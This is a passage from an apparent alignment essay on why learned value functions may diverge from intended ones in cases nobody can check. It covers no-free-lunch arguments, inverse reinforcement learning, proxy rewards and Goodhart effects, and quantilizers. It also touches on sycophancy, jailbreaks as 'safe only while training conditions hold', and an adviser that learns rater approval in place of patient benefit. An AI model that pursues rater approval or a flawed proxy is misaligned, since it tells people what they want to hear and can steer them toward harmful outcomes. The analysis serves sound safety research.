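Outside that range, a sensible learner can go wrong even on an easy problem. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. Suppose the learner sees labels only for the eight strings that begin with 0 and chooses the simplest rule that fits. That rule is likely to be "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight strings. If coin tosses had decided which strings to label, the same learner would very likely have found the right rule. They add that such short strings are only an illustration, since which rule counts as simplest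 is sensitive to the programming language until the set is much larger. We can't choose at random which value judgments to verify. Some considerations never vary among checkable cases, such as whether a treatment's effects outlast everyone who could observe them, just as the first digit never varied among the labeled strings.

A learner can be allowed to decline some cases. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that a guarantee for arbitrary new cases needs either assumptions about their structure or a learner that does not always commit to an answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) takes the second approach, while assuming that the correct function belongs to a known class. The learner receives labelled cases from a distribution P and unlabelled ones from a distribution Q, and returns a function and the set of cases to which it will apply that function. Its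 rejection rate on Q is at most its rejection rate on P plus the distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Checkable and uncheckable cases don't overlap, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows the learner to reject every uncheckable case.

Caution of this kind can reduce the expected loss even under the uniform average, because the theorem holds only if both kinds of mistake count equally. Suppose recommending a bad plan causes a loss of 10 and turning down a good one causes a loss of 1. Averaged over all labellings, a learner that recommends every unjudged plan loses 5 per plan, and one that turns them all down loses 0.5. An adviser that turned them all down could avoid much of the harm without knowing anything about the uncheckable cases, but it would not help the patient with the rare disease, who has to choose some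 treatment.

### More judgments leave the odds unchanged

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each candidate function and updates it on the data. For B and A, after verified judgments d₁ to dₙ, Bayes' rule gives

P(B | data) / P(A | data) = P(B) / P(A) × [P(d₁ | B) / P(d₁ | A)] × … × [P(dₙ | B) / P(dₙ | A)]

Each factor should also be conditioned on the earlier judgments, unless the judgments are independent once the function is fixed. If B and A give each verified judgment the same probability, even if that probability is less than 1, each factor in square brackets is 1. The odds after the data are then the same as the odds before, however large n is. The same holds for B and G.

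The probability of B can still rise a lot, which could mislead a company that watched only that number. Suppose B starts at 0.3%, A starts at 0.1%, and the other 99.6% belongs to functions that the data rule out. Afterwards B is at 75% and A is at 25%, but the odds between them are still 3 to 1.

If the learner starts by giving every possible function equal probability, the calculation reproduces the no-free-lunch result. Ebtekar and colleagues show that such a learner's predictions for new cases stay at chance however much data it sees. They also consider a researcher who picks functions at random from those that fit the training data until one passes a test on held-out cases. That function is still random on every case outside the training and held-out sets. Similarly, a company that trained many advisers and released one that passed its tests would still rely on the biases of the training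 process in cases no one can check.

### When raters make mistakes

The odds stay fixed only if the labels are correct. Christiano, Cotra and Xu observed that one mislabelled question makes their human simulator fit better than the direct translator, and we can calculate the size of this advantage.

Suppose raters supply 1,000 labels, of which 10 are wrong because the raters share a misconception. A, which predicts what raters approve of, predicts all 1,000 labels correctly and gives the data a probability of 1. B disagrees with 10 of them. To keep B in the running, the learner has to treat those 10 as noise, for instance by assuming that raters report the wrong verdict 1% of the time. B then gives the data a probability of

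0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰

Each correct label lowers the odds of B relative to A by about 0.0145 bits, and each wrong one by about 6.64 bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. The total is 14.4 + 66.4, or about 81 bits, which is a factor of roughly 2 × 10²⁴ in favour of A. B would have needed prior odds over A of that size to end up equally probable.

This is the worst case for B, because it assumes that A predicts every error. If A predicted only half of them and treated the rest as noise, its advantage would fall to about 35 bits, still a factor of tens of billions. If the errors were random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, A would have no advantage, because it couldn't predict them any better than B could. The calculation therefore applies to errors that follow a pattern.

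For those errors, more data of the same quality makes things worse. At the same error rate, 10,000 labels would favour A by about 808 bits. A learner might begin with a strong preference for B, perhaps because A must include an account of how raters think, but that preference is fixed and the evidence for A keeps growing. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by treating human feedback as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information. If the channel's capacity stays the same, extra feedback cannot push the error below a certain floor. A powerful learner that has already extracted the useful signal can keep reducing its training loss by fitting regularities in the channel. The paper connects this with reports of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear.

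The company could find and correct the ten wrong labels. A would then be wrong about those ten cases, but B would have a new natural rival, "what the correcting experts approve of", which would also fit every label. The company could also give the learner another candidate, B combined with an account of how raters err, of the kind that researchers on preference inference try to build. If that account predicted the ten errors, the data would again favour neither A nor the new candidate, and the choice between them would depend on the prior odds.

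### The record of machine learning

An obvious objection is that machine learning works. Trained networks recognise new photographs and solve mathematical problems they have never seen, which would be extremely unlikely if the uniform average described the problems people give them. The networks' biases must suit those problems, perhaps because networks favour simple functions and real data tend to be simple.

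Ebtekar and colleagues argue that such a record cannot ultimately justify a bias. They apply the counting argument one level up, treating each learning problem as a single case and its complete solution as the label. No matter how many problems people have solved, every possible solution to the next one fits the record equally often. The same argument applies to evolution. In their toy model, creatures survive each day only if they compute the right output for that day's input. If the initial population is a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

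Taken at face value, this argument undermines all learning from experience, and few people will give up on machine learning because of it. It also assumes that every possible sequence of problems deserves equal weight, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject.

A narrower worry, which does not depend on general scepticism, is that the record consists only of problems whose answers somebody could check. It therefore fits "networks extend correctly" and "networks extend correctly where people can check" equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point with "saferous", a variant of "grue". It means safe while some condition E holds, as it does throughout training, and dangerous otherwise. They suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing a condition of this kind.

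Still, the objection has some force against G. The average error on plans 7 and 8 is 1/2 as long as each plan is equally likely to be good or bad given the six verdicts. That could in principle be true of uncheckable cases even if checkable ones were perfectly regular, but nobody has a good reason to believe it about medicine. A learner that had picked up the regularities of physiology would have some grounds for calling plan 8 bad, since the plan clashes with the patient's other drugs.

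The record is much weaker evidence against A. Predicting what raters will approve of is an ordinary learning problem, and networks may be very good at it. An adviser that correctly predicted whether raters would approve each new treatment plan, including the ones they couldn't check, would be another success for machine learning, but it would still recommend the familiar-looking plan to the patient with the rare disease.

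## Inferring what people value from their behaviour

People also give evidence of their values by how they act, including in situations that no developer thought to ask them about. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high total from a given reward function, which scores what happens at each step. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead tries to infer a reward function that explains the behaviour people have shown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application to Google Maps that used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

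What people do depends on what they want, what they believe and how well they pursue it, so a system could predict someone's behaviour perfectly without knowing what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Alice holds cards that beat every hand Bob could have except one, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites for this hand, but both explanations fit what she did.

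### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann define a person's policy, π, as the actions the person would take in every situation they could face. A *planner* p turns a reward function R into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs π for every reward function.

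This result resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, but it assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more data can't help even in principle. Examining every emerald would settle Goodman's riddle, but here the rival pairs predict the same action in every situation and still differ on what the person wants.

Take a patient who has to take a pill every day. She takes it on workdays and skips it on days off. All five of these pairs fit:

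| Pair | Reward for taking the pill (workday, day off) | Reward for skipping it (workday, day off) | Planner | What an assistant maximising the reward would aim for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Picks the highest reward, but forgets pills on days off | A pill every day |
| Fully rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the highest reward | Pills on workdays only |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows her actual habits, whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |
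| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Picks the lowest reward | Pills on days off only |
| Forgetful, reversed | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | Picks the lowest reward, but forgets pills on days off | No pills |

Each of the four ways to take or skip the pill across the two kinds of day is best under some reward function in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann call the fully rational, indifferent and anti-rational pairs degenerate, because an observer can construct them mechanically from any policy. Under the fully rational pair, everything a person does is what they wanted, including their mistakes. That can be a sensible reading of a single habit, since the pill might make her drowsy and she might prefer to be alert on her days off, but it can't be right for a whole life.

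The medical adviser's training data allow the same two readings. When clinicians choose the familiar-looking plan for the patient with the rare disease, their choice fits function A if their planner makes no mistakes, and function B if their planner goes wrong when the benefit is hard to see.

### Why simplicity does not exclude the degenerate pairs

Learners usually get around no-free-lunch results by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

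1. Any pair that fits a person generates the person's policy, because applying p to R gives π. So no such pair can have a much shorter program than π itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for π into a degenerate pair. For the fully rational pair, those lines give a reward of 1 to whatever action π would choose and 0 to the others, and then pick the highest.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

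Any reasonable pair of values and a method of acting on them also has a reversed version, with a minus sign on each. The reversed pair is almost as simple, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish a plausible account of someone's values from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias, while the degenerate pairs specify none of them. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include how large that effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

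A lot depends on this conjecture. Suppose a learner halves a pair's prior probability for every extra bit of program. A degenerate pair that needed 20 more bits than the reasonable one would then have a prior about a million times lower. So if the reasonable pair were the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour, the learner could find it by preferring simpler programs. Physicists face a similar problem, since they could in principle explain the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happened. Few people think this discredits simplicity in physics.

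Still, brains may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward, and then the shortest program for a person's behaviour might not contain anything worth calling their values. The reversed pair, whose two minus signs add very few bits, is also a more serious problem here than in physics. Two minus signs in a physical law change only the notation, but an assistant that maximised the patient's reversed reward would try to stop her taking any pills.

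Simplicity still fails to identify the right pair when a program's running time counts as well as its length, because the indifferent pair takes barely longer to run than the policy. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, but they would first have to know which pair is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation of behaviour can establish these assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. Examining the person's brain might also help. If Alice was reasoning about the odds on the cards, that would suggest she wanted the money, but an observer would have to work out which parts of her brain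 represent the odds.

### Several rewards fit even a rational person

Suppose we did know the planner, and the person always chose the plan with the highest total reward. More than one reward function would still fit. The best-known reason is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. It gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

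R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. Along any path the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan. (States where the process ends must have a Φ of 0.)

For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose a patient can go to a clinic or rest at home. The trip has a reward of −1 and treatment has a reward of 10 one step later, for a total of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Resting has a reward of 0 and leads to a partial recovery worth 5 one step later, for a total of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so she goes to the clinic. Now set Φ to 20 for the clinic and 0 everywhere else. The reward for the trip becomes −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 and the reward for treatment becomes 10 − 20 = −10, for a total of 17 + 0.9 × (−10) = 8. The new rewards make it look as if she loves arriving at clinics and hates treatment,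 but they lead to the same choice because both totals are unchanged.

Potential shaping is harmless in a new environment if the reward depends on where people actually end up. It can cause errors if the learner attaches the reward to the action alone, because the reward then reflects where the action used to lead. Rawat and Rust show that such reward functions can be equivalent in the old environment but predict different behaviour in a new one. Suppose the clinic closes, so that anyone who sets out for it ends up back at home. Under the original rewards, setting out is now worth −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, and resting is better at 4.5. A learner that assigns a reward of 17 to the act of setting out values it at 17 + 4.5 = 21.5, so it wrongly predicts that she will set out for the clinic.

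Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued such ambiguities for many kinds of data. One arises when outcomes are uncertain and behaviour depends only on the average reward. Suppose an operation succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 5, and so does the reverse. If a drug is worth 6, patients with either reward function choose the drug. At a hospital where the operation succeeds 90% of the time, the averages become 9 and 1, so a patient with the first reward function chooses the operation and a patient with the second still chooses the drug.

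Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the odds of an action's outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as people's values often do. They also note that if the states reachable in the new environment are very different, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

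Observing people in more environments reduces this kind of ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can identify the reward function up to a constant. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses a learner that changes the environment another player faces, with the aim of recovering that player's reward only well enough for strategic purposes. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do after a change.

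All of these methods need an assumption about the planner. Without one, more environments don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs fit the person's behaviour in every environment. Even a modest disagreement about the planner can be impossible to settle. For example, people sometimes choose differently in what look like identical circumstances. Two standard explanations are that they are responding to considerations the observer can't see and that they prefer to randomise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that these explanations can give identical predictions.

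### Predicting an AI from its behaviour

A company has a related problem when it needs to predict, from its medical adviser's past recommendations, what the adviser will do in unfamiliar cases. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much such an observer can predict. They assume that the observer knows the AI's goal, that the AI makes the decisions it expects to serve that goal best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer doesn't know what the AI believes about other environments.

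The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Of every 100 patients in training, 40 have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all 40, and treatment 0 works for 20. The company now wants to use the AI for patients who take another medicine that holds their blood pressure at that level. The training data don't show how the other 60 patients would have responded at that blood pressure. So the AI might believe that, out of 100 patients, treatment 1 would help anywhere from 40 to 100 and treatment 0 anywhere from 20 to 80. It might rate treatment 1 as much as 80 percentage points better than treatment 0 or as much as 40 points worse, so the observer can't rule out either recommendation.

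The more common the new condition was in training, the more decisions the observer can rule out. If 90 of 100 patients had had that blood pressure, with treatment 1 working for 80 of them and treatment 0 for 30, then treatment 1 would be at least 40 points ahead whatever the AI believed about the other 10. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can never rule out any decision if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how.

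They also consider an AI that has learned a proxy for its intended goal, as an adviser with function A would have. In the original example, suppose that whenever a patient is healthy, the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time. The AI might then rate treatment 1 as much as 64 points worse, instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, there is no useful limit on how much worse the AI might rate it.

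These are worst-case bounds, which treat every world model that fits the data, however contrived, as possible. A real system's inductive bias may make it much more predictable. But the example shows that an adviser could have exactly the right goal, perform perfectly in training and still surprise the company, because its beliefs about new cases are as underdetermined as its values.

### Inferring values from other values

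In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues more optimistically that the structure of human values makes them predictable even for outcomes nobody has encountered. Most of us have never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but we can be confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. We infer this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health, rather than from how the cousin has behaved around scorpions.

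The proposal gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value that o has for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and staying well a value of 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 20% without a vaccine and 5% with one. Being vaccinated then has an impact of −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, even if she cares nothing for vaccines in themselves. An AI that knew how she felt about flu could work out how she would feel about a vaccine that didn't exist yet.

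This would strengthen the case against G. A drug combination is valuable because of its effect on the patient's health, so G could be right only if health itself became bad whenever nobody could check.

The proposal does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it relies on the kind of assumptions they said were necessary. One is that people value means according to how well those means serve their ends. Applied strictly to the patient who skips her pills, this assumption implies that she doesn't want the pills' benefits on her days off, or doesn't believe in them, but she may just forget to take them.

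It also assumes that the AI can identify the basic values. Miriam might get vaccinated to avoid flu or to get her doctor's approval. Both explanations have the same structure, so the structure doesn't show which is right. The company would face the choice between B and A again, this time about the values at the bottom of the hierarchy.

Finally, the formula uses the person's own beliefs. Suppose the patient with the rare disease thinks that the familiar-looking plan has a 60% chance of a good outcome and the odd-looking one 40%, when the true figures are the other way round. By the formula, she values the familiar plan more, which agrees with A. To reach B's verdict, the AI has to replace her beliefs with more accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should do that, and gives the example of someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it is nearly harmless. There is plenty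 of evidence that the smoker is wrong, but nobody can confirm that the AI is right about the two treatment plans.

Even so, the proposal makes the problem smaller. The AI needs a set of basic values and many factual predictions, rather than an arbitrary verdict for every uncheckable case. Many of those predictions rest on medicine that people have tested.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a different assumption about the planner. It studies how to infer the preferences of someone who starts out making poor choices and improves with experience. This assumption allows for mistakes, but it relies on the person getting feedback, and nobody gets useful feedback on a choice between two thirty-year treatment plans.

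### What explicit verdicts add

Explicit verdicts remove some of the ambiguity that behaviour leaves. The patient who skips her pills could tell her doctor that she meant to take them. A person who says that a successful operation is better than a failed one rules out the reward function that gave 10 to failure, which we could not do by watching them choose the drug, however many times they chose it.

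In theory, comparisons can do even better. Suppose people compare every possible pair of fragments of behaviour many times, and the chance of each verdict follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons fix the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. The result depends on people making mistakes, because how often they pick the worse option shows how close the two options are. Raters who never made mistakes would reveal only the order. If people compare only complete histories, their comparisons leave some potential shaping undetermined.

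Real raters will not follow the formula exactly, and they may have several objectives. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters answer that two options are incomparable, as a patient might when one plan offers a longer life and the other fewer side effects. In their setting, the only ambiguity left with a single objective is a constant added to the reward, but more remains with several objectives.

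A verdict is also behaviour, so it depends on the rater's skill as well as the rater's values. This does no harm when judgments have been verified, but no one can verify a verdict in the rare-disease case. A clinician who picks the familiar-looking plan might prefer familiar plans, or might care only about benefit and be mistaken about which plan offers more. The company could not tell which by asking for the same verdict repeatedly, but it might find out by asking the clinician what the verdict was meant to assess.

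## How much harm a hidden disagreement can do

Suppose the medical adviser's value function matches the company's on 9,999 treatment plans out of 10,000. The remaining plan is terrible, nobody can check it, and the adviser gives it the highest score. If the adviser only scores plans that doctors bring to it, and they bring each plan equally often, the error affects one consultation in 10,000. If the adviser searches all 10,000 plans for the highest score, it recommends the terrible one every time.

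### Four states of a railway junction

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves several theorems about how much harm a hidden disagreement can do. It compares a human value function f with an agent's value function g over a set X of possible states of the world. In the simplest version, X is finite and values run from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best.

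- An *optimiser* shifts probability towards states that g rates highly. With no power it leaves the starting probabilities alone, and extra power never lowers the expected value of g. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up on states that g rates at or near its maximum.
- A *proxy* is any g that passes the test of similarity to f that the developers can enforce. Here the test is that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states.
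- A proxy is *catastrophic* if the expected value of f falls to its minimum as power grows, whatever the optimiser and the starting probabilities. It is *η-catastrophic* if the expected value of f ends up at η or below.

In one example, two trains are approaching a junction where an agent controls two switches. Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value (f) | Agent's value (g) |
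|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The Boltzmann optimiser multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg), where k is its power, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting probability is 1% for a crash and 33% for each of the three other states.

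| Power k | Chance that both go straight | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 82% | 7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 80% | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 18% | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The expected value of g rises throughout the table. The human value rises at first and then falls sharply. It rises at first because the agent also prefers going straight to taking either of the two slower options. Judged by its average result, the agent at k = 10 looks better than no agent.

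### One unchecked case

Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. One such proxy matches f everywhere except at the worst state, which it rates 1. If β is smaller, a proxy that disagrees with f on even one state fails the test, so only f passes. The threshold is 25% for the junction's four states, about 0.1% for ten two-way switches and less than one in a billion for thirty.

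Suppose people have verified the agent's values perfectly on every state except one they can't check. The disagreement rate can still be 1/|X|, which meets the theorem's threshold, but the damage depends on which state is unchecked. If it is the crash, the human value can fall to 0. If it is the state where only train 1 turns, the agent can overrate it, and the result is 0.4. If it is either of the two best states, the worst result is 0.7. So a single unchecked state can lead to catastrophe only if that state is itself catastrophic. The company can't easily rule that out for its medical adviser, since a treatment whose harm appears after decades is both very bad and hard to check.

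States that people rate as perfect offer some protection. If f takes at least three different values, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/|X|, where m is the number of perfect states. Suppose people rated "both go straight" at 1.0, and an agent wrongly gave the crash the same rating. The two states would tie for the highest rating, and some optimisers would settle on the better one. The proxy wouldn't count as catastrophic, because the definition requires every optimiser to fail. But a Boltzmann optimiser that started with equal probabilities would still crash the trains half the time in the limit. The protection also depends on ratings being capped at 1. A typical reward model's scores have no maximum, so a crash could score higher than a perfect outcome.

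In a world that varies continuously, no test of this kind can rule out a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues assume the developers can guarantee that f and g rarely differ by more than a small tolerance on states sampled from a fixed probability density. They prove that some catastrophic proxy meets this guarantee, however small the tolerance and the permitted rate of disagreement are. Its graph has a spike at the worst state that is too thin for the sampling to hit often.

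If g were guaranteed to be within 0.05 of f in every state, the state that g rated highest could be at most 0.1 worse than the best one. Verified judgments can't provide that guarantee, because it would have to cover the uncheckable cases too.

### Agreement that breaks down at the extremes

The spike is a patched rival, but natural, unpatched rivals can also diverge from the intended function. Alexander (2018) notes in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* that people with strong grips tend to have strong arms, though the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arm. Alexander thinks that concepts such as happiness work similarly. Everyone agrees that a rich person with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But Scandinavian countries rank highest in surveys that ask people to rate their lives, while Latin American countries rank highest in surveys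 of positive emotion. Two people could learn "happiness" from the same clear examples, weigh life satisfaction and positive emotion differently, and notice the difference only when they compare Finland with Costa Rica. Similarly, giving to charity is good and robbing the poor is bad under different moral theories, but someone with the power to remake the world would create very different futures depending on which theory they followed.

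Two correlated measures often diverge only mildly at the extremes. Suppose grip and arm strength follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. The strongest grip among 1,000 people will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and that person's arm strength will on average be 2.92 above. Choosing by grip therefore yields slightly less arm strength than choosing by arm strength directly, but choosing the best grip from a larger group still yields stronger arms on average.

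A similar correlation can also hide a disaster. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies to a prompt:

| Reply | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the replies the model normally writes, the correlation between acceptability and reward is about 0.88. A reply drawn at random has an average acceptability of 0.74, but the reply with the highest reward has an acceptability of only 0.4. So the company can't tell from the correlation on ordinary cases whether a search for high reward will find an acceptable reply. That depends on how large the reward's errors are for the replies the search selects.

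Some errors, such as a constant added to every score, do no harm, and the effect of others can change as optimisation gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, stronger selection can improve true quality throughout, improve it and then damage it, damage it immediately, or damage it and then improve it. Tests at one level of optimisation therefore don't reliably predict results at the next. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It suggests that these forms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, so a weak system may show no sign of the later ones.

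### Leaving something out, or weighing it wrongly

In an older model, the harm comes from what the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) assumes that people care about several features of the world, that more of each is better, and that limited resources force trade-offs. The agent's proxy includes only some of these features. Reducing an omitted feature frees resources for the included ones, so an agent that fully maximises the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. The paper concludes that, under a further condition, this eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off.

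*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) accepts the first step and disputes the second. In its example, the true value of a state is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a gain if it started with 2 of each. The model guarantees a loss only if the omitted feature can fall far enough, and here beauty cannot fall below 0.

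Neth also objects that the further condition excludes any value function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail under such functions too. Neth replaces it with Actual Balance, which requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. When both hold, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than leaving them alone. Actual Balance holds when the world starts with 3 of each feature but fails when it starts with 2.

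Neth's other complaint is that the older model covers only proxies that leave features out, while a proxy might include everything people care about but get the weights wrong. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible combinations of features are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a human value of η or less. (The frontier consists of the feasible combinations in which no feature can increase without another decreasing.) In their example, a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still, with the wrong weights, sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

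In Neth's example, the worst points on the frontier are the two corners, each worth 4.25, so including beauty in the proxy does not improve the worst case. But the weights have to be badly wrong to produce that case. A proxy that counts happiness twice as heavily as beauty ends at a total of 6.47, just below the best possible 6.64. It reaches the happiness corner only if it counts happiness at least 19 times as heavily. This could somewhat reassure a company that knew its adviser's weights were roughly right, but the company would also need to know that they stayed roughly right in cases no one can check.

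### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues' theorems are all about whether a catastrophic proxy exists, and they don't give the probability that training would produce one. That probability depends on the learner's inductive bias, and Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked function is not particularly natural.

In the junction example, suppose the crash is the only uncheckable state and its score after training is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The best checkable state scores 0.9, so there is a 10% chance that the agent rates the crash higher and prefers it to everything else. With twenty uncheckable states and an independent random score for each, the chance that at least one beats the best checkable state rises to 88%. But independent scores are as unrealistic here as they are in the uniform average behind the no-free-lunch theorems.

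*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes beyond an existence result, but relies on a similar assumption. It gives a lower bound of d/p bits on the information about people's values that an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and d measures how far the required level of safety is above what an arbitrary objective would achieve. If the required level is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, while a comparison between two replies supplies at most one bit.

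Their main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one tells the agent nothing about the others. In an extension, they sort outcomes into groups and let the agent generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the bound could still be enormous. That is plausible if the groups are small, but a learner that understood physiology could generalise across many treatments.

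Some dangerous errors are realistic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that is correct except that it gives a small extra reward to one instrumental goal, a state that matters only as a step towards something else. In the paper's example, an agent that maximises the proxy stays in that state forever. A medical adviser could similarly come to value reassuring scans for their own sake. Clinicians would soon notice a patient having weekly scans, but they might miss the same mistake in a thirty-year plan.

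### Optimising less hard

If the harm comes from extreme search, a developer can limit the search. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to choose, ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the top few per cent. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the main guarantee that picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

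Suppose clinicians would recommend the terrible plan from the start of this section one time in 10,000. An adviser that picked from the top 1% of their recommendations would choose it at most 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser would always choose it. But over 100 independent decisions, the adviser's chance of making at least one terrible recommendation could reach 63%. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

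Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information about people's values a designer can convey, optimising some objective by some limited amount does better than acting with no information. This too is an existence result, and it doesn't specify how much to optimise.

Neth considers finding the amount of optimisation by trial, which means optimising a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and building a better one. Neth acknowledges that this requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, which is hard when the effects are delayed or unmeasured. People cannot make that judgment in uncheckable cases.

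Limiting the search also helps much less against natural rivals. A quantilizer protects people from options that are rare in the base distribution, such as the terrible plan. But most clinicians would choose the familiar-looking plan for the patient with the rare disease, so an adviser that sampled from their recommendations and ranked them by approval would usually choose it too.

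## Whether the simplest value function is the intended one

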